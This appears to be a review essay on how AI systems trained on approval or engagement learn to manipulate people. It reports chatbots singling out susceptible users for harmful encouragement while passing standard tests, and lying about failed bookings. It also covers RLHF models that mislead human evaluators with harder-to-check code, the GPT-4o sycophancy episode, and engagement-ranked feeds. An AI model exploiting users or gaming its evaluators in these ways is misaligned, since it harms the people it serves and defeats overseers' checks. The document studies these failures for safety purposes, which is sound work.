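Users would probably not all reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues made most of the users in the therapy setting sensible. The background information suggested that susceptible users were dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, and that the others were independent. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the rest appropriate advice.

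Some invented probabilities explain why training favours this split. Suppose good advice pleases 90 percent of independent users and 20 percent of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 10 percent of independent users and 90 percent of susceptible ones. The average approval is then

good advice for everyone: (0.98 × 0.9) + (0.02 × 0.2) = 0.886

encouragement for everyone: (0.98 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.9) = 0.116

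each group gets what it prefers: (0.98 × 0.9) + (0.02 × 0.9) = 0.900

Treating the groups differently earns the most, but only 0.014 more than giving everyone good advice. A company watching its average rating would hardly notice the change. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect it either, since the chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

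The four settings differ in how well they support Russell's argument. In the therapy and political conversations, users already wanted what the chatbot encouraged, so it could earn its reward by pandering to them without changing their minds. In the booking setting, it gave users a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to Russell's argument, because users were undecided at first and the chatbot made them more likely to take the harmful option. But the researchers had arranged for users to enjoy the harmful choice and give better ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic.

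Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to spot.

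Training with conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore show what can happen with short horizons but don't test whether a chatbot would gradually change someone over many conversations.

Simulated users have since become a way to train ordinary assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximize its average rating from a simulated user across a whole conversation, to improve it before real people use it. Its evaluation checks each answer against a list of 10 to 12 requirements for the task. This check suits the paper's purpose, but an assistant that had learned to exploit an unusually trusting user could still pass it.

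### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. Twenty characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

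GPT-4o checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with the second method:

| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
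| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou report in their summary a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter on the same task, even though its posts became more popular.

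The link between deception and success is also weak in one of the sales results. After training with the second method, Qwen's pitches beat those of the original model only 50.5 percent of the time, but they misrepresented products about 40 percent more often. The extra false claims brought in almost no extra customers and may have been a side effect of writing more enthusiastically.

Participants in a follow-up preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This is evidence that what appeals to simulated customers can also appeal to real ones. GPT-4o detected false claims in fewer than 3 percent of the pitches, so the result doesn't show that such claims persuaded participants.

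"Competition" here means choosing between two drafts. The model didn't face a rival that was also learning, so the experiment couldn't produce the escalation seen in hide-and-seek. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied agents bidding against each other and found that more lying didn't always help. One group of strong models won 80 percent of contests when the instructions didn't mention deception, but 66 percent when they allowed it and the models lied more.

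Results from small models may not apply to the best current ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested how often models deceived customers in eight kinds of service when they had an incentive to do so. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never deceived customers in most of the eight. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that El and Zou trained, deceived customers in many more of them. But these results don't show how the newer models would behave after further training on sales.

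### How easily simulated people change

In all these experiments, the designers decided how far the simulated people could be moved. If the strong left user needed 17 opposing articles instead of 10 to reach the 75 percent limit, polarizing that user would yield 11.45 clicks, fewer than the 12 available without polarization. A recommender trained on such users should learn to leave their views alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their polarization rule greatly simplified, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. These simulations are good evidence that training can find a way to increase reward by changing people if one exists, but they don't show whether one exists for real people or how much it would increase reward.

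People may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. Adding such users to the polarization experiment would make each opposing article less effective, and could stop the strategy from increasing the controller's reward.

Users played by language models avoid some of these hand-written rules, but they depend on a prompt and on what the model learned about people from its training data. Their reactions could contain errors that nobody notices, and a program trained on these users can exploit those errors as the hide-and-seek agents exploited the movement rule. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns that modelling choices strongly affect the results of recommender simulations. It adds that experiments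 on real platforms are more realistic, but they are usually short and the platform's policies restrict them.

### Keeping preferences within a trusted range

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a recommender will change people before anyone deploys it, and then training it to avoid changes that nobody has judged safe. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect records of what existing recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
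2. Train a network to infer people's preferences from these records and predict how they will change. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
3. Choose some changes to treat as safe. Carroll and colleagues use two standards. One is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if recommendations were random, which they call a natural shift.
4. Use the network to simulate the same people under the new recommender and under each standard.
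5. Reward the new recommender for items that people enjoy at the time and would also have enjoyed under the safe standards.

The recommender then trains on

engagement now + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two standards count. The safe changes define a *trust region*, a range within which the designers are willing to let preferences move.

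For example, suppose engagement on the circle of preferences is the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and an item, so that a perfect match scores 1. A recommender moves a user from 130 to 270 degrees and then shows items at 270 degrees. Engagement is now 1, but under the user's original preference it would have been cos 140°, or about −0.77, for the same items. The second term therefore cancels most of the gain from moving the user.

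The table gives the results over a session, with both standards weighted equally:

| Recommender | Engagement now | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, new reward | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, new reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

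With the new reward, the long-term recommender kept preferences much closer to the safe standards. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30 percent, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

These figures come from a recommender that trained directly on the simulated users. In practice, it would have to train on the network's predictions. When the researchers tried this, the total was still 15.5, compared with 3.4 for a long-term recommender trained on the same predictions without the safe standards. The predictions overrated harmful recommenders but still ranked them below the safer ones.

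Both standards of safety are imperfect. If a recommender helps someone discover an interest in astronomy, the method may penalize the recommender for changing that person. Random recommendations also influence people, so they only approximate having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will reject some harmless systems.

### Staying close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* limits what the system does instead of how people change. It defines reward hacking as doing worse than a reference policy that designers already consider acceptable, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations that arise under this policy. The correlation, r, is 1 if the two rewards always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

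Average speed is a reasonable proxy by this definition, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. The correlation no longer holds when cars park on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the proxy and the true objective, but they measured it on policies trained on the proxy. How good a proxy looks can therefore depend on which drivers' behavior is used to test it.

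The repair is to penalize a policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the reference policy. Training maximizes

proxy return − λ × √χ²

with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ measures how much the proxy varies under the reference policy. The penalty shrinks as the proxy improves, so λ is 0.6σ when r = 0.8 and zero when r = 1. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations differs from the reference policy's.

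Suppose a car on the ramp stands still 1 percent of the time under human driving. If the new policy makes it stand still 2 percent of the time, then

χ² = (0.02 − 0.01)² / 0.01 + (0.98 − 0.99)² / 0.99 ≈ 0.01

If the policy makes it stand still half the time, χ² is about 24. With r = 0.8, the penalty is 0.06σ in the first case and nearly 3σ in the second, so blocking the ramp is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy by more than that.

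The penalty comes from a theorem showing that if a policy's proxy return exceeds the reference policy's by more than the penalty, its true reward is also higher than the reference policy's. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

The usual penalty in chatbot training compares a policy's individual actions with those of a reference policy, rather than comparing the situations they lead to. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step receives almost no penalty, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual glucose levels detects this drift. The same reasoning would apply to a recommender that shows slightly more extreme posts each week.

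The table gives the true reward in four settings (higher is better). The last column gives the result of training directly on the true reward.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
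| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four settings. It also achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but little in the epidemic. The results somewhat overstate the penalty's effectiveness, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which designers usually can't measure. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward was itself the output of a larger model trained to predict human preferences.

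*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. Robust optimization means searching for the policy that performs best in the worst case, which suits designers who know roughly how good their proxy is but not where it fails.

For a recommender, the obvious reference policy is the one already in use. If that policy is harming people, a penalty for departing from it will help preserve the harm. Designers would also need to estimate how well clicks correlate with what users value, which means asking at least some users about things that clicks don't record.

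## Experiments with human participants

In a simulation, the designers decide how easily people change. Experiments with real participants don't depend on that choice, but researchers can usually keep people for only a few minutes and pay them little. In some experiments, people judge a system's work and their approval serves as its reward. In others, the system tries to steer what people choose or believe, or sets the rules of a game they play for money.

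### People as judges

A designer who can't write a good reward can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour instead. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to the goal. A program finds a reward function that fits these choices, the agent trains on that reward, and the person then judges new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

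Another robot was supposed to grasp objects with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the judges saw the scene from a single angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. The post doesn't give the number of judges or the trick's success rate, so the case shows only that training on human judgments can produce such behaviour.

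Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect in language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and the other to write programs.

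For the questions, the reward came from a network trained to predict human ratings. One version learned from ratings of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. There weren't enough human ratings of programs, so the researchers imitated how people check them. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

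Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
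| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs, although the models had barely improved at either task. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But these programs were harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on a few tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stuck to one side, whereas the original sometimes defended both answers.

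Some of the programming result is unsurprising, because the reward depended only on two easy tests. But the evaluators wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen. Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for true correctness, which meant choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness improved, and mistaken approvals rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

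The misleading outputs were also hard to detect automatically. A detector that almost perfectly recognized flawed code from a model trained to sabotage its work did little better than guessing on these programs. However, the models were small even for 2024. The passages also averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in the three minutes allowed, and the researchers did not test whether judges with more time would have caught the errors.

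### Steering choices in simple tasks

Wen's models affected people only through a single verdict, but a controller can also act on the same person repeatedly and use each response to plan its next move. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained controllers, which they called adversaries, to do this in simple online tasks.

An adversary would have needed far too many attempts to learn directly from people, so the researchers trained it in two stages:

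1. They recorded people doing the task normally. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict each person's next choice.
2. They froze this network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, much as the Go researchers had trained attackers against a frozen KataGo. The adversary earned reward when the network behaved as the researchers wanted.

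The adversary then faced new participants. In two of the three tasks, the network tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used the network's summary of them to choose its next move.

In one of these tasks, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary tried to make them favour one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It assigned rewards to the target square when the participant was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the participant was unlikely to see them. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone with no preference. The effect was smaller than on the network, which had chosen the target 76.4 percent of the time.

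This kind of steering didn't have to cost participants money. Someone who found all 25 of the target's rewards and none of the others would earn 25 cents, the same as random clicking earns on average. The result is evidence of control over people's choices, but it doesn't show that the steering harmed them.

The steering also depended on a good model of the person. The researchers trained another adversary against a Q-learning program, the kind of learner that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their recommender. This adversary raised the target's share to only 58.1 percent when tested against the network that imitated people.

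In another task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 participants averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

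The last task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries by the same method. They rewarded one for its own earnings and the other for ending the game with a small gap between the two players' earnings.

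The selfish adversary began with generous repayments, which encouraged people to invest. It then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. The fair adversary repaid more throughout, and its 155 participants increased their investments over the game. The gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with either the selfish or the random partner.

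The fair reward has a loophole of its own, because it counts only the gap. Both of these rounds would satisfy it equally well:

participant sends 5, adversary returns 0: 15 units each

participant sends 20, adversary returns 30: 30 units each

The fair adversary encouraged larger investments, but it could earn its reward without making anyone better off. A designer who wanted both players to prosper would also have to reward the adversary for their total earnings.

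### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can change what people believe. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. A language model tried to persuade each participant to accept a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

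In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. A month later, the researchers recontacted people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

To make the chatbot more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The researchers also trained chatbots to imitate the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

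| Change | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a chatbot to make up information (largest Llama model) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that false claims were a by-product and not the reason people changed their minds. Chatbots were most persuasive when they offered many facts, or what looked like facts. Those told to focus on information were 27 percent more persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Once the researchers accounted for the total number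 of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive.

The reward model left out accuracy, much as the recommender's proxy left out well-being. It rewarded replies for changing minds, so nothing in the selection of replies protected accuracy. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 29.7 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average. But persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict, since among models given the same general chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

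Tailoring arguments to participants' views or backgrounds mattered less than many people had feared, adding an average of 0.43 points. This is somewhat reassuring after the simulations in which chatbots singled out susceptible users, but the effect could still be large for a few people.

Participants could stop after two turns without losing their basic payment, yet they continued for seven on average. But they had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose such demanding conversations in everyday life. AI's ability to persuade has probably increased since that study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary participants, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI could be more persuasive than the experts.

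### Rules that people vote for

Designers can also reward a system based on people's own choices. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a program to divide money within a group and rewarded it for winning votes.

Four people play the game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule determines how to share it out.

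Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and each of the others contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund is then 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. Three standard rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.00 | 6.40 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.89 | 7.77 |

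Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares let people benefit without contributing, and when real groups played under this rule, their contributions fell over time. Sharing by coins contributed preserves the original inequality. Sharing by fraction favours the poorer players, but the richer player in this example ends up with 5 + 3.89 = 8.89 coins and would have done better by keeping all 10. In groups with unequal starting amounts, poorer players increased their contributions under this rule, but richer players didn't.

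Koster and colleagues used much the same approach as Dezfouli and colleagues. They recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate how these people played and voted, and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the votes of these simulated players. They then tested the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The resulting rule mostly rewards players for the fraction they contribute, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. In the tests, each group played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a final set of paid rounds. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees and tested them with 244 new players. The referees divided the fund themselves and earned £2 for each vote they won.

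| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% of 244 players |

The AI's rule also balanced the group's total earnings and equality well. But its advantage over sharing by fraction was small and disappeared in the most unequal groups, where the AI's rule received 47.4 percent of the vote.

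A program could win these votes without serving the whole group by taking from the one richer player and giving to the other three. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which political theorists call the tyranny of the majority. In one experiment, they trained a second program in the same way, except that its simulated players were rational agents maximizing their own earnings instead of imitations of real people. When the players started with unequal amounts, this program followed that strategy and gave most of the fund to the poorer players.

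The plan failed with real people. The richer player soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and even the poorer players suffered. Of 736 participants, 421 (57.2 percent) preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular. The second program had learned to win votes from players who behaved differently from real people, much as an agent can learn to exploit a flaw in a physics simulator. The AI Economist's tax planner also trained with simulated workers who maximized their own well-being, so its tax schedules could have a similar weakness.

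Other helpful systems influence who interacts with whom. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier experiments in which people in a network chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. In one, adding a simple AI system to the network increased cooperation. In the other, cooperation increased when a system recommended that people break ties with uncooperative partners. The second system's recommendations followed a fixed policy, so it had no reward to exploit. Tacchetti and colleagues expect that more powerful trained systems could do better, but warn that such systems could also have unwanted effects, such as the polarization seen on social media.

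### When approval is a reliable reward

The investment game gives the clearest evidence that the reward makes a difference. Both adversaries used the same training method in the same game, but their rewards differed, and one learned to exploit people's trust while the other learned to share. A system that predicts people well can therefore exploit or help them, depending on what earns reward.

But rewarding a system for human approval isn't enough to make it helpful. Wen's models and the Democratic AI program both learned to win approval, yet the models misled their judges while the program produced a rule that worked well for most groups. The main difference is probably how much people knew when they gave their approval. Koster's players had spent ten rounds under each rule, could see what everyone earned and knew that their votes affected which rule they would play under next. Wen's judges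 had a few minutes to check an argument or a piece of code and never had to live with the consequences of accepting a bad one.

The Democratic AI program also had few ways to deceive anyone. It could only divide the fund, and each player saw the result on the screen. It couldn't argue for its rule, hide a payment or delay a cost until after the vote. Governments and companies can do all of these things, so votes would be a less reliable reward for a system that advised them. Players could also respond to a bad rule by keeping their coins, as the richer ones did, an option that people who depend on a service may not have.

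The studies also differed in their aims, since Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries to find weaknesses, whereas Koster and colleagues wanted a popular rule and compared theirs with plausible rivals. Koster and colleagues could check what their program did because it had no memory and they could draw its whole policy as a simple chart. A tougher test would have been to train a program to win votes while leaving players with as little money as possible. If it succeeded, players' votes would be a poor guide to their interests even in this simple game.

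Random assignment makes the effects on political opinions credible. The evidence on choices is weaker, because Dezfouli and colleagues compared their results with an even split between the two squares or with groups of people they had recruited earlier. Both teams also set out to influence people, since Dezfouli's team rewarded its adversaries for steering them and Hackenburg's team instructed its chatbots to persuade them. Only the claw and Wen's models learned to mislead people when their designers wanted something else. They made bad work look good, but did not produce the lasting changes in tastes or beliefs that Russell's argument predicts.

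A proper test of that argument would need a system that kept learning from the same people for weeks or months, with a reward that included their later behaviour. None of these experiments used one. A Democratic AI session lasted 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, and Dezfouli's participants received 40 cents plus what they earned in the task. People might be more careful with more money at stake. With more time, they might notice that a partner's generosity never lasts, but a controller would also have longer to learn how each of them responds.

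## Deployed systems that act on people

Companies run chatbots, social media feeds and pricing software on the same people for months or years, which few experiments can do. They know what they have trained these systems to do but publish only part of it. Outsiders must infer what a system optimizes and what happens to its users, then show that the first caused the second.

### The GPT-4o update

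On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of its GPT-4o model. It was noticeably more *sycophantic*, a word that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

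OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can have this effect even if it counts for much less than the old one. In this invented example, a flattering reply does slightly worse than a balanced one on the primary signal but much better with users:

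| Reply | Primary signal | User rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Flattery earns more as soon as user ratings count for over a quarter of the total.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated ratings, but it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also involved memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a version that lacked only the feedback signal.

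The checks before launch failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' reactions. If people reward flattery, a trial that measures their approval has the same flaw as a reward based on their approval.

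OpenAI describes the model's replies but not what users did after reading them. The episode is therefore good evidence that a widely used chatbot can become sycophantic against its designers' wishes, and fairly good evidence that user feedback contributed. It doesn't show that the model changed anyone's beliefs or habits, or that it gained reward by doing so.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage replies that people enjoy and later regret, but it would also increase the risk that training favours replies that change what satisfies people.

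### Lawsuits against OpenAI

In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

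No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that the service reminds people to take breaks. But an average can hide a small group of heavy users, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot harmed a similarly small group. By 17 November, California and Oregon had also sued, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) and Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026).

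The claim about engagement goes further than OpenAI's own account of the April update. The company's examples of reward signals don't include time spent on ChatGPT, but it does look at usage patterns when it tests a new model. A company that trains several versions and keeps the one people use most is selecting for engagement, even if no version was rewarded for it.

### What engagement ranking shows people

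Social media feeds provide better evidence about effects on people, because researchers have been able to assign users to different feeds at random. Much of this work concerns Twitter, which became X in July 2023. The platform published part of its ranking code that year. For each post, a network predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The ranker then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

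score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

In 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the settings it published in August 2026. The table shows how much this can matter, using two invented posts and a weight of 0.5 for likes throughout:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with 13.5 | Score with 5.0 |
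|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.2% | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Provocative claim | 2% | 0.8% | 0.118 | 0.050 |

With the old weight, the provocative claim comes first although far fewer people like it.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what this kind of ranking selected. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all their tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

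The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but preferred the political tweets in the newest-first feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking followed what people reacted to rather than what they said they wanted.

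Asking people what they want has its own drawback. Re-ranking the tweets by each user's stated preference reduced hostility, but mostly by leaving out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap between reactions and values. They surveyed 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values posts expressed. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to go against users' values, with a correlation of −0.15.

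Replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but Democrats in particular often replied to posts that conflicted with their values. If the ranker treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more such posts, which provoke more replies. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop but have not tested it experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. The loop can work without changing users if they already like to argue.

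### Effects on political opinions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on opinions by randomly assigning 4,965 paid American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect.

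| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The algorithm showed people more political posts, especially conservative ones, and more posts by activists. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since people who had already followed such accounts kept seeing their posts. It may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no change in political attitudes.

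The researchers told PsyPost (2026) that the effects on opinion were small by the usual standards but appeared after only seven weeks. The estimates come from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. These people may differ in other ways from those who had chosen or accepted the algorithm. Even so, the random assignment makes this strong evidence that the feed changed opinions.

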